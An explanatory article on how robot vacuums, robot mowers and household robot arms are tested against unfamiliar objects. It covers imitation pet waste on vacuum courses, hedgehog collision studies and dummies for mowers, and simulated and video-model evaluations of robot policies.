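This is a particular problem if the maker trained the robot on imitations. iRobot bought joke-shop waste for its training images, and a tester might buy the same product. The robot would then be tested on an object almost identical to one in its training images, so its score would be weak evidence of how it handles real waste.

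Such a test could even rank robots in the wrong order. In the hypothetical comparison above, the detector trained on imitation waste would score 20 points higher on a course that uses imitation waste, but in a home it would miss twice as many piles as the detector trained on real waste.

For the same reason, a robot that hits the imitation waste might do better with real waste. The imitation waste alone can't explain a score of 0 out of 6 at CNET, though, because the robots with that score also ran over a sock and a cord.

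A tester could reduce the problem by making fake waste from several materials and changing them between rounds. Reviewed's mixture of brownie mix and peanut butter was a good choice because a manufacturer is unlikely to have trained a robot on it. A robot that avoided joke-shop waste but hit the brownie mixture had probably learned what the joke-shop product looks like. To find out whether either result holds for real waste, someone would still have to test the robot's detector on photographs of it.

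The other objects are predictable too, since Lanctot's page lists them and shows where they lie. A maker could photograph similar objects on similar floors and train on the pictures, though none of these tests provides evidence that any maker has. A reviewer could check by replacing a few objects with others of the same kind, such as a black cable with a white one, and comparing the scores. A large drop would suggest that the robot had learned the course's particular objects better than others of the same kind.

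### Recognising an object or just missing it

According to *Test Bench 1.0*, RTINGS.com's introduction to its current tests, the course is meant to assess how consistently a robot can spot, identify and react to hazards. But the avoidance score measures only the reaction. A robot might avoid a shoe because its camera recognised it, because a depth sensor detected something tall, or because its route happened to pass elsewhere.

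The waste CNET placed in a corner shows how much this can matter. It was the only obstacle that the Yeedi M14 Plus hit and the only one that the Roomba 205 avoided. The Yeedi avoided the same kind of waste in the other two placements, so it probably failed in the corner because of its position or its cleaning route. The Roomba hit the waste in both easier placements, so it may simply not have cleaned that far into the corner. The scores alone aren't enough to confirm either explanation.

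The combined result is still the right thing to measure for buyers, because they need the robot to stay off the waste regardless of how it does so. But understanding how a robot handles rare or unfamiliar objects requires knowing why it avoided each obstacle, because depth sensors and labels fail on different objects. None of these published obstacle lists includes anything as unusual as a hearing aid.

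A tester could separate the causes by adding harmless objects that resemble hazards, such as a dry leaf next to the imitation waste. A robot that steers round both hasn't shown that it can tell them apart. TechGearLab partly addresses this by scoring how close to the waste the robot cleans and how thoroughly, so a robot that avoids the waste by leaving much of the room uncleaned gets a lower score.

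### Objects that nobody announced

Competitions for household robots have gone further than product reviews by including objects that the teams don't know in advance. One example was the tidying task at the World Robot Challenge, held in Japan in September 2021. *World Robot Challenge 2020 — Partner Robot* (Matsushima, Noguchi and colleagues, 2022) describes the robot that won second prize, a Toyota machine with an arm. It had 15 minutes to collect about 20 objects from the floor and tables and put each in the place for its category. Most of the objects were on a published list, but the organisers kept a few secret until the trials.

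The robot found objects with one set of models and classified them with CLIP, which matches pictures to text. The team wrote a description for each listed object, such as "a photo of a blue coffee can". They also trained the last layers of the classifier on 748 photographs from their laboratory and 556 from the venue, where the light was different.

The table gives the results from all six trials. The first row is the sum of the five listed categories, including tools.

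| Objects | Category recognised | Put away | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All listed objects | 63 of 67 | 45 of 67 | 39 of 67 |
| Tools only | 20 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Unlisted objects | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

The robot recognised the category of 94% of the listed objects but only half of the unlisted ones. The study's table and text give different counts for the unlisted objects, but both work out to half (2 of 4 in the text). If the two groups were equally easy and the attempts independent, a gap this large would occur by chance about 1 time in 100 using the table's figures, or about 1 time in 30 using the text's. This is fairly convincing evidence that the robot recognises listed objects more often, but with so few unlisted objects, its true rate on them could be far above or below 50%.

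The gap combines two effects, because the unlisted objects were not in the classifier's extra training and also lacked the descriptions that the team had written for the others. The software also had no separate way to recognise that an object was unlisted, so it treated each one like a familiar object and chose a category, although the rules also allowed it to put unlisted objects in a place reserved for unknown things.

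Matsushima and colleagues recorded recognition and tidying separately, which the vacuum courses don't do. Their robot recognised all 20 tools but put away only 9, because tools were small and hard to grip. A combined score of 45% would not have shown that the robot recognised every tool. In the part of the contest most like a vacuum test, the robot had to cross a room without touching small objects on the floor. It succeeded in four of six trials.

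The competition also gives some evidence about training for a known course. The team collected more photographs during the first four trials and retrained the classifier. The team's total score, which had been between 245 and 630, rose to 730 in the fifth trial. Matsushima and colleagues credit the new photographs for the rise, but the score fell to 400 in the sixth trial, so luck may have played a large part.

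The older RoboCup@Home competition has adopted a similar tidying task in one of its leagues. Reviewers of robot vacuums could borrow the idea of secret objects by adding a few to their fixed courses in each test, such as a hearing aid or a child's hair clip, and reporting those results separately. Once a video showed the objects, makers could train their robots on them, so reviewers would have to keep replacing them. A new set might be easier or harder than the last, so reviewers would still need the fixed objects to compare this year's robots with last year's.

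## What did tests of robot mowers on hedgehogs find?

The best-known tests of robot mowers used hedgehogs that had died in care. Hedgehogs are active mostly at night, when some owners run their mowers, and wildlife rescue centres in several European countries suspected that mowers were causing a growing share of the cuts they treated. Sophie Lund Rasmussen, a hedgehog researcher at the University of Oxford, led a series of experiments to find out what happens when a mower meets a hedgehog.

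### Eighteen mowers and 216 collisions

In *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2021) tested 18 mower models on hedgehogs that had died at Danish rescue centres. They ran each model at hedgehogs of four sizes in three positions: on the side with the back to the mower, on the side with the belly to the mower, and standing with the head towards it. That made 12 runs per model, all in daylight on flat lawns. The mower usually started 3 metres away, far enough to reach full speed before the collision.

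The researchers sorted the outcomes into six categories.

| Category | What the mower did | Harm to the hedgehog |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Turned away without touching it | None |
| 1 | Nudged it, then turned away | None |
| 2 | Flipped or partly lifted it, then turned away | A slight bruise at most |
| 3 | Drove onto it without breaking the skin | A few cut spines or minor bruising at most |
| 4 | Drove onto it and cut it | From a small puncture to decapitation |
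| A | Drove over a hedgehog small enough to fit under the blades | No visible injury |

No run ended in category 0, so every mower that detected a hedgehog did so by touching it. Of the 180 runs outside category A, 107 ended with a nudge or a flip, 28 in category 3 and 45 with a cut. The models differed widely. Among these runs, Gardena's Sileno Life cut a hedgehog in none of its 10, while Honda's Miimo HRM 3000 did so in 8 of its 9.

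Rasmussen and colleagues report that no model detected the smallest animals, dependent juveniles under 200 grams. In 36 of the 54 runs with juveniles, the mower passed over the body and left no visible injury. But the researchers had set every machine to its highest cutting height to keep the test lawn intact, and at a lower setting the blades might have hit some of the same animals. The claim that no model detected juveniles also seems slightly too strong. One Honda model turned away after contact in 10 of its 12 runs, and three of the 12 involved a juvenile, so it must have detected a juvenile at least once.

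### A mower without a camera can't misclassify anything

Most of the mowers detected obstacles with a collision sensor or by measuring the current in the wheel motors, which rises when something blocks the way. Neither method identifies the obstacle. These mowers drove over hedgehogs because the animals offered too little resistance to be detected, not because the mowers misidentified them.

Four of the models also had ultrasonic sensors, which measure distance from echoes. These sensors didn't detect the hedgehog before contact, perhaps because their makers had designed them for larger obstacles.

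The 2021 study also mentions "camera vision", but the number of runs listed for that feature is consistent with only one mower having it, apparently the Robomow RS635 PRO. That mower cut the hedgehog in 3 of 11 runs. Rasmussen and colleagues don't explain what its camera was for, so the result can't show whether the software failed to recognise a hedgehog or wasn't designed to detect one.

This limits how far the study applies to newer machines. *Igel vor Mährobotern wirksam schützen*, a motion to the German parliament by Ebner, Mayer and colleagues (2026), cites the study among tests showing that mowers don't reliably recognise hedgehogs despite their cameras and sensors. The study provides good evidence about bumpers but almost none about cameras.

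### How live hedgehogs react

Because a dead hedgehog can't run away, a realistic test has to position the body the way a live one would stand. In *Facing Danger*, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2023) watched 50 live hedgehogs at night as a mower without blades drove towards them. The animals had recovered at a Danish rescue centre and were about to return to the wild. Each faced the mower twice, once with the headlights on and once with them off. The mower approached at 38 centimetres per second, and the researchers stopped it half a metre away, or one metre for the first ten animals.

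A hedgehog rolled into a ball in only one of 100 encounters with a mower, although people often assume that frightened hedgehogs do this, and the German motion repeats the assumption. In 43 encounters the hedgehog stood with its snout tucked in, and in 15 it ran away. In the other 41 it stood with its snout exposed, either facing the mower, side-on or facing away. Younger hedgehogs reacted more boldly than adults, and hedgehogs were more cautious in their second encounter.

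The experiment may understate how often hedgehogs curl up. The researchers had placed each animal with its snout tucked in, so some of the 43 may have stayed as they were. The mower also stopped about 1.3 seconds short of contact, and more hedgehogs might have curled up once it touched them. But a camera has to detect a hedgehog before the mower reaches it, so training the software mostly on pictures of curled-up hedgehogs would prepare it for a posture that would seldom appear in time.

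### Nineteen mowers on a coconut mat

The second collision study built on the findings from live hedgehogs. In *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs (Erinaceus europaeus)*, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2023) tested 19 models, none with a camera. They placed dead hedgehogs in six positions on a coconut mat, the surface already used in European mower safety tests. The bodies weighed 250 to 600 grams, as do young hedgehogs that have recently left their mothers. This time the mowers ran at their recommended cutting heights.

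The researchers had offered to include machines from various makers, but only Husqvarna and STIHL supplied any. Most of the tests took place at Husqvarna's headquarters in Sweden, and both companies helped pay for the research, according to the University of Oxford's *Researchers develop hedgehog safety test for robotic lawnmowers*. Both companies therefore had an interest in the findings, although the 2021 study's results include cuts by mowers from both.

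In one run, a mower turned away before touching the hedgehog. When the researchers repeated the run, the mower drove onto the body, a category 3 result. They suspect that in the first run it had reacted by chance to something larger in the background, such as the camera filming the test. Without the repeat, they might have concluded that the mower could detect hedgehogs at a distance.

A hedgehog's height predicted injuries better than its weight or circumference. The estimated risk of a cut rose with height up to about 7 centimetres and then fell. This may be because a very low body fits under the blades and a tall one meets the front of the mower squarely, while one in between can slip under the front and still reach the blades.

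The researchers also wondered whether thawed bodies were too soft, since a live hedgehog tenses its muscles. They ran 12 tests on frozen bodies and concluded that firmness made no difference, but the data are too limited to support that conclusion. Their best estimate is that the odds of injury differed about fourfold between frozen and thawed bodies, and the 95% interval calculated from their figures runs from 0.5 to 33 times. Rasmussen and colleagues warn that the sample was small, but they find the result an encouraging sign that a dummy doesn't need exactly the same composition as a real hedgehog.

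The two studies had different results for design features. In the 2021 study, mowers with fixed blades cut the hedgehog in 27 of 50 runs, while those with pivoting blades, which fold away when they hit something harder than grass, cut it in 18 of 130. Skid plates and front-wheel drive also seemed to help. The later study found no clear effect of any feature. Its analysis allowed for differences between individual models. The earlier analysis treated repeated runs of the same mower as independent, which makes chance differences between a few models look more certain than they are. But the later study tested only two models with fixed blades, so it could easily have missed a real benefit of pivoting ones.

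### The proposed safety test

Rasmussen and colleagues then designed a standard test in which a dummy replaces the dead animal. The mower drives at a dummy on a coconut mat over concrete. One dummy weighs less than 400 grams and is 7 centimetres high, close to the height with the greatest estimated risk. The other represents an adult that weighs more than 600 grams and is at least 10 centimetres high. The tester places each dummy in three positions, facing the mower or turned partly to either side, and runs the test 20 times in each position, making 120 runs.

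A mower is labelled "safe for hedgehogs" only if all 120 runs end in categories 0 to 2. A single cut fails the test, and a mower that drives onto a dummy without cutting it can't have the label either. Even so, a mower that would cut one hedgehog in 100 has about a 30% chance of finishing all 120 runs without a cut.

The rules suit bumpers better than cameras. A mower that nudges every hedgehog gets the same label as one that steers round them all, although the researchers call avoiding contact the desired outcome. The protocol sets no light level, so a tester could certify a mower in daylight even if its owner will use it at night. The test also uses a coconut-fibre mat on a concrete floor, whereas a camera's software has presumably learned what hedgehogs look like on grass. The mat could make the software miss a hedgehog that it would recognise in a garden, or make the dummy easier to see.

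### What a dummy has to match

The Oxford dummy is 3D-printed from a soft, rubbery plastic, and the researchers intend to publish the design so that any maker can print it. The version they described in 2023 had no head, so its front and back looked the same. The missing head hardly matters when testing a mower that detects obstacles with a bumper, but a camera system trained on photographs of hedgehogs might reasonably fail to recognise the dummy.

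In a German project, the Leibniz Institute for Zoo and Wildlife Research (Leibniz-IZW) in Berlin, the crash-test company CTS and the computer magazine *c't* set out to build a hedgehog dummy for every kind of mower sensor. The institute's own account, *Crash tests, emergency brake assistants and night bans* (Zwilling, 2025), explains that the dummy needn't look real to a person, as long as a mower reacts to it as it would to a hedgehog. It lists five ways in which mowers detect objects. The requirements in the table follow from how each method works.

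| Sensor | What the dummy must match | What would make the test too easy |
|---|---|---|
| Bumper contacts | Height, weight and firmness | A heavy or stiff body that pushes back harder |
| Ultrasound | Shape and the echo from the spines | A smooth, hard surface with a stronger echo |
| Laser | Height, shape and reflection of light | A body that is too tall or too shiny |
| Camera | Outline, colour, spines and posture | A colour that stands out from the grass |
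| Heat sensor | Surface temperature | A body warmer than a live hedgehog |

A heated dummy can test a heat sensor more realistically than a dead hedgehog can. A thawed hedgehog is about as warm as its surroundings, so a mower that relied on heat would probably miss it and seem worse at detecting live hedgehogs than it is.

In October 2024 the partners compared prototype dummies with dead hedgehogs. They tested whether mowers detected each and forced collisions to compare the damage. Zwilling reports that the injuries were very similar, but that the dummies were still slightly too heavy and too stiff. They would therefore resist a mower more than a hedgehog does, which would tend to make them easier for a mower with a bumper to detect. The team planned final tests for spring 2025.

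CTS now offers the resulting dummies for sale. Its product page, *Biofidelic hedgehog*, lists six versions between 180 grams and 1.8 kilograms, one of them curled up. They have a skeleton, soft tissue, fur and spines, and an optional heater warms them to 35 degrees. The lightest is in the weight class of the dependent juveniles, which the Oxford proposal leaves out. Detailed results comparing how well cameras detect the dummies and real hedgehogs would be more useful than the list of parts.

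According to heise online's *Crash test*, manufacturers could use the dummies to prove that their mowers protect hedgehogs, and magazines could check those claims the same way. A good score would mean less if the manufacturer had trained its software on pictures of the same dummy. The same applies to robot vacuums tested with fake waste from a joke shop.

### Do mowers with cameras avoid hedgehogs?

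A camera can let a mower react before it touches anything. The 2021 study lists top speeds of 21 to 39 metres per minute for Husqvarna's mowers. At those speeds, a mower that recognises a hedgehog one metre away has between 1.5 and 2.9 seconds to stop or turn, which should be enough for a small detector running on the mower.

Some results are encouraging but come with little detail. A reviewer for the online retailer Galaxus used Mammotion's Yuka Mini, which has a camera, for eight weeks and found that it consistently recognised and steered round a dummy hedgehog. This is one reviewer's experience with one dummy, published by a shop, and the reviewer still recommends mowing only by day.

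In their motion, Ebner and colleagues mention a German test from 2025 in which five mower models did not reliably avoid hedgehogs. They say more recent tests show substantial progress, especially in mowers that combine cameras with lasers, which can detect a body without recognising it. But the motion gives no avoidance rates, so it doesn't show how large the progress is.

Detection is harder in the dark, and the motion mentions no test at night. An ordinary camera captures little detail of a brown animal on an unlit lawn, and headlights may cast shadows unlike those in daytime training images. Segway Navimow has added a heat sensor to the three cameras and the lidar of its H5 Pro. ifun.de's *Neue Mähroboter zur IFA* reports the maker's claim that the sensor detects small animals in the dark and that the mower then stops its blades and changes its route. A sensible check would use heated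 dummies on a cool night and again after a hot day, when the ground is still warm and a hedgehog stands out less.

### Labels and night bans

Rasmussen hopes that the European standard for robot mowers will include her test. In June 2025, Hedgehog Street's *Research* (2025) reported that the European Garden Machinery Federation, which represents the makers, would soon introduce a hedgehog test, though the Oxford dummy still needed final adjustments. Eleven months later, Ebner and colleagues wrote that Germany still had no standardised test to guide buyers. The German dummy project aims for a national standard that would make such tests mandatory. The groundwork is expected to continue until 2027, according to the motion.

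Many German campaigners want a quicker remedy: keeping mowers off lawns at night. Cologne, Leipzig, Mainz, Göttingen and Munich have already restricted night mowing. A ban works even if a mower can't recognise a hedgehog, although some hedgehogs are also active by day. Towns can hardly check every garden, so the motion asked for software that blocks mowing from an hour before sunset to an hour after sunrise. Some makers have introduced default settings that protect hedgehogs, and Navimow supports night bans.

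The case for a ban depends partly on how many hedgehogs mowers injure. The Leibniz-IZW analysed 370 reported cases of cuts, and 47% of the animals died. The cases were spread evenly over the week. Anne Berger, a biologist at the institute, argued that this points to robot mowers, because they are the only such machines that people may legally use on Sundays. But she also told the University of Oxford that people find most of the injured hedgehogs days or weeks after the accident. This weakens her argument, because such delays would spread the reports across the week even if nearly all the injuries happened on weekdays. The collision tests prove that some mowers can cause severe cuts, but not how often this happens in gardens.

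In June 2026 the German parliament's environment committee recommended rejecting the motion, which also called for compulsory certification by 2030. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Umwelt, Klimaschutz, Naturschutz und nukleare Sicherheit* (2026) records the arguments. The conservative CDU/CSU said there was little reliable data, a ban would need a new bureaucracy to enforce it, and wilder gardens would help hedgehogs more. The Social Democrats thought this wasn't a federal responsibility and said that, as far as they knew, mowers made in Germany already protected hedgehogs. The Greens, who had proposed the motion, also thought European makers were well advanced, but wanted certification so that cheaper imports without hedgehog detection couldn't undercut them. Without a standard test, buyers have no reliable way to tell which mowers protect hedgehogs.

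## Can failures be found in simulation before a robot enters a home?

Rasmussen and colleagues needed 216 physical runs to test 18 mowers on one kind of obstacle. A robot with arms has to handle many kinds of object, so testing it takes far longer. Someone has to watch each trial in case the robot breaks something, then put everything back. At an assumed three minutes per trial, the 10,030 tasks in one simulated test would take a real robot about 500 hours, and the maker would have to repeat them whenever it changed the robot's policy.

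Some trials are also too dangerous to stage. The Google DeepMind report *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of sharp objects that could break a computer screen, plastic on a stove and broken glass on the floor. A maker can instead test the policy in a physics simulator, on edited photographs, or in a video that a model generates as the robot acts.

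### Changing one thing at a time

A physics simulator stores the shape, position and weight of every object and calculates what happens when the robot touches it. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) started with LIBERO, a popular set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a can of soup in a basket. They separately varied the layout of the objects, the camera position, the arm's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the light, the background and the image noise. They tested ten policies, and the table gives the success rates of three under some of these changes. π0 is the predecessor of the π0.5 policy described earlier.

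| Change | π0 | π0-FAST | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 85.5% | 97.1% |
| Camera position | 15.8% | 66.4% | 59.7% |
| Arm's starting position | 6.6% | 24.8% | 37.2% |
| Objects added or moved | 70.4% | 70.3% | 77.1% |
| Light | 79.6% | 73.0% | 85.8% |
| Background | 78.5% | 67.7% | 92.4% |

High scores on the unchanged tasks poorly predicted scores on the changed ones. π0 succeeded in 94% of the unchanged tasks but in only 7% when the arm started in a different position.

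Adding unfamiliar objects to the scene hardly affected π0 and four other policies, but moving the object they had to pick up lowered their success considerably. Fei and colleagues conclude that the policies had learned where an object usually lies rather than what it is. When the researchers changed the instruction from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, the policies usually still went for the alphabet soup.

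The added objects were of 416 kinds, but the robot only had to ignore them. None of the seven changes requires it to pick up an unfamiliar object, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that it could handle one, such as a hearing aid.

Varying one thing at a time also makes a policy look more robust than it would be in a new home, where the light, the background and the positions of objects all differ at once. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of unchanged tasks, 60% with a moved camera and 75% with different light. If the two changes act independently, success with both should be

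60% × 75% / 90% = 50%.

Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 runs each, and success was consistently lower than this rule predicts.

Newer policies score higher on the final benchmark. The best policy in the 2025 study scored 69.6% without extra training on varied scenes. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0% for a newer policy, also without extra training, compared with 96.8% on ordinary LIBERO. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% on the final benchmark and 98.2% on ordinary LIBERO for a policy trained on the official demonstrations. These percentages don't estimate how often a robot would succeed in real homes, partly because Fei and colleagues removed tasks that all or most policies solved. The results also come only from simulation and weren't checked against real trials.

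### The right order and the wrong failure rate

A simulated test can rank conditions correctly by difficulty and still give the wrong success rates, as in this invented example.

| Condition | Real success | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Usual kitchen | 90% | 45% |
| New background | 70% | 35% |
| Dim light | 50% | 25% |
| Unfamiliar object | 30% | 15% |

The simulator ranks the conditions correctly by failure rate, but its predicted rates are off by 30 percentage points on average. In the usual kitchen, the robot fails in 10% of real trials, while the simulator predicts 55%. The ranking is enough to decide which condition needs more training data, but the maker needs an accurate failure rate to decide whether the robot fails rarely enough to sell.

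Researchers often measure agreement in order with Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1)),

where n is the number of conditions or policies and d is the difference between the predicted and real rank of each. It is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the pairs of predicted and real rates follow a straight line. Both equal 1 in this example, because every prediction is half the real value. Only the average error reveals the problem.

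Another measure, mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), weights ranking errors by the difference in real success rates. For each policy, it takes the largest real difference from any policy that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, then averages these differences across all policies. If a simulator swaps two policies with real success rates of 60% and 50% but places a third correctly, the MMRV is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0) / 3, or about 0.07. An MMRV of 0 means that the simulator swapped no policies.

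### Do simulators agree with real robots?

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators with reality, using five policies, nine tabletop tasks, 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each simulator's ranking of the policies and their ranking in the real runs.

| Change | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER | REALM |
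|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance of the scene | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Layout | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Wording of the instruction | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Unfamiliar object to handle | 0.5 | not included | 0.7 |

In the real trials, unfamiliar objects reduced success the most. REALM reproduced this result, but in VLA-Arena, changes in layout reduced success far more than unfamiliar objects did, and SIMPLER did not test unfamiliar objects. A robot maker that relied on VLA-Arena or SIMPLER could have missed the policies' greatest weakness.

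The real ranking is itself uncertain. Each policy had five real runs per task, or about 45 for each type of change, so its success rate for each type has a standard error of up to 7.5 percentage points. Policies with similar success rates could easily be ranked in the wrong order by chance.

In the same study, training the policies on a few simulated demonstrations per task raised REALM's average rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.88. But with 20 demonstrations per task, the relative effects of the changes became less realistic than with no demonstrations. The researchers think the policies had adapted too closely to the simulator.

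Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025) checked their own simulation, *REALM*, against a real robot arm. They adjusted the friction and inertia of the simulated arm's joints until it followed recorded movements of the real one. They then compared nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated runs, covering three policies, seven tasks and five kinds of change. The share of each task completed in simulation closely matched the share completed in reality, both overall and for each kind of change. REALM contains more than 3,500 objects, far more than such a check can cover.

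Simulated results can match real ones well overall but still be badly wrong for one object. In *X2Real* (2026), simulated and real success rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.74 across all tasks, but a policy that put glasses on a wooden shelf in 70% of real trials never succeeded in simulation. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 for picking up objects, based on results from 752 real tasks, but had less real data for opening and closing things.

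### Editing the robot's own photographs

Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) say that building an accurate simulator of a new place can take months. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, another Google DeepMind study, they tried to predict failures by editing photographs instead. They tested two policies trained on over 3,000 demonstrations to grasp blocks, soft toys, small cans and artificial fruit. Each policy succeeded in about 65% of trials under normal conditions.

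The method starts with photographs that the robot's cameras took at the beginning of normal trials. An image generator edits each one according to an instruction such as "add a person close to the table". It makes four versions, and a vision-language model picks the best or rejects them all. Software then feeds the edited picture to the policy and reads out the policy's features, the internal numbers that describe the scene. It measures how far these features f are from the features f_i of a normal training picture:

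distance = 1 − (f · f_i) / (|f| × |f_i|).

A picture's anomaly score is its average distance to the closest few training pictures, much like the nearest-neighbour scores for unknown objects. The researchers set the threshold so that the share of normal pictures scoring below it matched the policy's normal success rate. With 70 normal pictures and a success rate of 65%, the threshold is the 47th-lowest score. If 90 of 100 edited pictures score above it, the method predicts 10% success.

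Majumdar and colleagues tried twelve changes: three colours of light, three table colours, four added objects, a person near the table and a different table height. They checked the predictions with more than 500 real trials.

| Policy | Rank correlation | Average error in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid policy, which also plans a path to the object | 0.8 | 10 points |
| Plain diffusion policy | 0.7 | 19 points |

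Changing the table height cut the hybrid policy's real-world success rate from about 65% to 10%, while a person standing nearby made little difference. The method correctly predicted that changing the table height would be worse, which would have been hard to guess.

The predicted failure rates are less reliable. With about 20 real trials per change, even perfect predictions would miss by up to about 9 points on average by chance. The hybrid policy's error is close to that. The largest error, 19 points, is about twice what chance would explain, although the researchers describe errors up to that size as roughly within the range of noise.

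The results also depended on how many training pictures the method used and how many of the closest pictures it averaged. Other settings gave rank correlations between 0.49 and 0.79 for the hybrid policy and between 0.17 and 0.75 for the other policy. The published settings were among the better ones, but a maker without real trials wouldn't know which settings to choose.

An unfamiliar picture doesn't always lead to failure, as McAllister and colleagues' example of the black ceiling showed. Using the policy's own features should help, because the policy may have learned to ignore the ceiling. But when Majumdar and colleagues replaced the edited pictures with real photographs of the changed scenes, the average error was still 20 to 21 points, so unrealistic editing can't be the only cause. However, this check used only about 20 photographs per change instead of 100.

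The ranking still helped to improve the hybrid policy. The researchers collected about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions that the method had ranked worst for it. After further training, the policy succeeded two to seven times as often in those conditions. It also improved under other light and table colours for which they had collected no new data.

The laptop, candle and two bins in this experiment were things to ignore while grasping something familiar, so it doesn't test how a robot handles an unfamiliar object either. An edited photograph also can't show that an object is unusually heavy, and the method covers only the start of a trial, before the robot has touched anything.

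### A video that responds to the robot

A video model can generate the rest of a scene from its first image. Choromanski and colleagues adapted Veo 2, Google's video generator, to predict what a robot's four cameras would record as its two arms moved.

Each test of an unfamiliar object started with a real photograph from the robot's overhead camera. An image generator added the object to the photograph, and a version of Veo generated matching pictures for the other three cameras. The policy received all four pictures and an instruction, and planned the robot's next movements. Veo then generated video of the result, and the policy used the new pictures to plan again. After eight seconds of video, a person judged whether the robot had succeeded.

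The researchers first compared eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five familiar tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Veo's predicted success rates ranked the versions accurately but were lower than the real rates. For the unfamiliar scenes, the researchers used five versions and made four kinds of edit: adding a coloured cloth background, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to handle. They then rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects to check the predictions. The study used more than 1,600 real trials in total.

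Veo predicted that the policy that did best on the familiar tasks would be affected least by the soft toys, more by the background and most by the new object. The real trials confirmed this, with an MMRV of 0.06 and a Pearson correlation of 0.86. That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks if it rests on only the four kinds of change, because unrelated numbers would then give a correlation at least as strong, positive or negative, about one time in seven.

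The new objects were a toy elephant, a toy jeep, a pink kitchen brush, a teacup and a zip pouch. This test is closer than the earlier ones to what a household robot needs to do, because the robot had to pick these objects up. All five versions did badly, so it was hard to tell which was best. In the videos, many of the failures seemed to happen because the robot went for a more familiar object. For example, when told to put the pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a banana.

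Choromanski and colleagues also looked for dangerous behaviour. In one generated scene, a person's hand was near a red block, and the robot touched the hand when told to grab the block quickly. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors still inside. When the researchers recreated both scenes with props, the real robot made the same mistakes. These scenes tested whether a policy would cause harm, unlike HomeSafeBench, which tested whether a model could report a hazard.

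### Errors on the objects that matter

Like an image generator, a video model is likely to be least reliable on objects that were rare in its training data. If the robot's policy learned from similar recordings, the policy and the video model may be wrong about the same object. A video model trained on few recordings of hearing aids might show one as a firm lump that is easy to grip, and a policy that can't pick up a real hearing aid would then pass the test.

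Some errors of this kind have already occurred. Choromanski and colleagues show a video in which an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is touching something else, and say that contact with small objects is still hard to simulate. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that an ordinary video model tended to show a task succeeding after the robot had failed to grasp the object. Its improved model cut the average error in estimated success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points, measured against a physics simulator instead of a real robot.

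*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven video models could reproduce the failures of robot policies. One test used pairs of scenes that differed by a small change, such as a moved object, that made a policy fail much more often in a physics simulator. In 95.2% of comparisons, the video models understated the drop in success. A robot maker relying on these models could conclude that a policy works in conditions where it often fails.

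Average success rates can also look right by accident. *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* (2026) reports an average error of 4.8 points for seven policies in 105 real trials. Its other scores imply that 9 of these trials succeeded and that the video model predicted 10 successes, but only 3 of those 10 were in trials that actually succeeded.

Agreement can be much better. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared six policies in 540 real trials and reported a correlation of 0.98 and an MMRV of 0.002. But its video model received the movements the policy had made in the real trial. If a robot drops a cup and reaches for it again, the recorded movements already suggest that something went wrong. Before any real trial, there are no recorded movements, so the policy has to react to the generated pictures. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) also warns that a model that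 replays recorded movements accurately may not be able to evaluate a policy.

Choromanski and colleagues expect training on more varied interactions to reduce the errors. They also argue that physics simulators have trouble with rare objects, because someone has to model each one, and soft objects and liquids are hard to simulate. Sedlacek and colleagues point out that video models, by contrast, don't guarantee correct physics or let a tester set an object's weight exactly. Majumdar and colleagues likewise recommend physics simulation for hidden properties such as weight, and expect better image editors to improve their own method.

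Both sides have a good point, because pet waste that smears when a gripper squeezes it would be difficult for a physics simulator to model, and a video model may have few recordings of it to learn from. The best reply to the objection is to check the simulator against real trials with the same kind of object. Choromanski and colleagues did this for five new objects, but none was soft waste or as small as a hearing aid.

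### What a clean result is worth

If a simulated robot fails, the maker can repeat the scene with a real robot and harmless props, as Choromanski and colleagues did. If it doesn't fail, the value of the result depends on how reliably the simulator reveals real faults.

Suppose a maker thinks there is a 50% chance that its policy mishandles hearing aids, and that the simulator never shows a fault that isn't real. If it would reveal a real one 90% of the time, a clean result leaves a probability of

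(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%

that the policy has the fault. If the simulator draws hearing aids badly and would reveal the fault only 20% of the time, the probability is still 44%. The maker can estimate the simulator's detection rate only by comparing it with real trials, and it may have none with hearing aids.

A simulation test that finds no failures therefore justifies moving on to careful real trials. It can also help the maker choose between policies if the simulator has ranked similar ones correctly before. But it doesn't show how often the robot will fail in homes, or how it will handle objects that weren't in the test.

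A small number of real trials can correct a simulator's average error. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) describes running some trials both in simulation and in reality, then using the difference to adjust a much larger set of simulated results. Suppose a policy succeeds in 60% of 1,000 simulated trials. The maker then runs 50 more trials both ways, and the policy succeeds in 65% of them in simulation but 55% in reality. The simulated rate was 10 points too high, so subtracting 10 points from the original 60% gives a corrected estimate of 50%.

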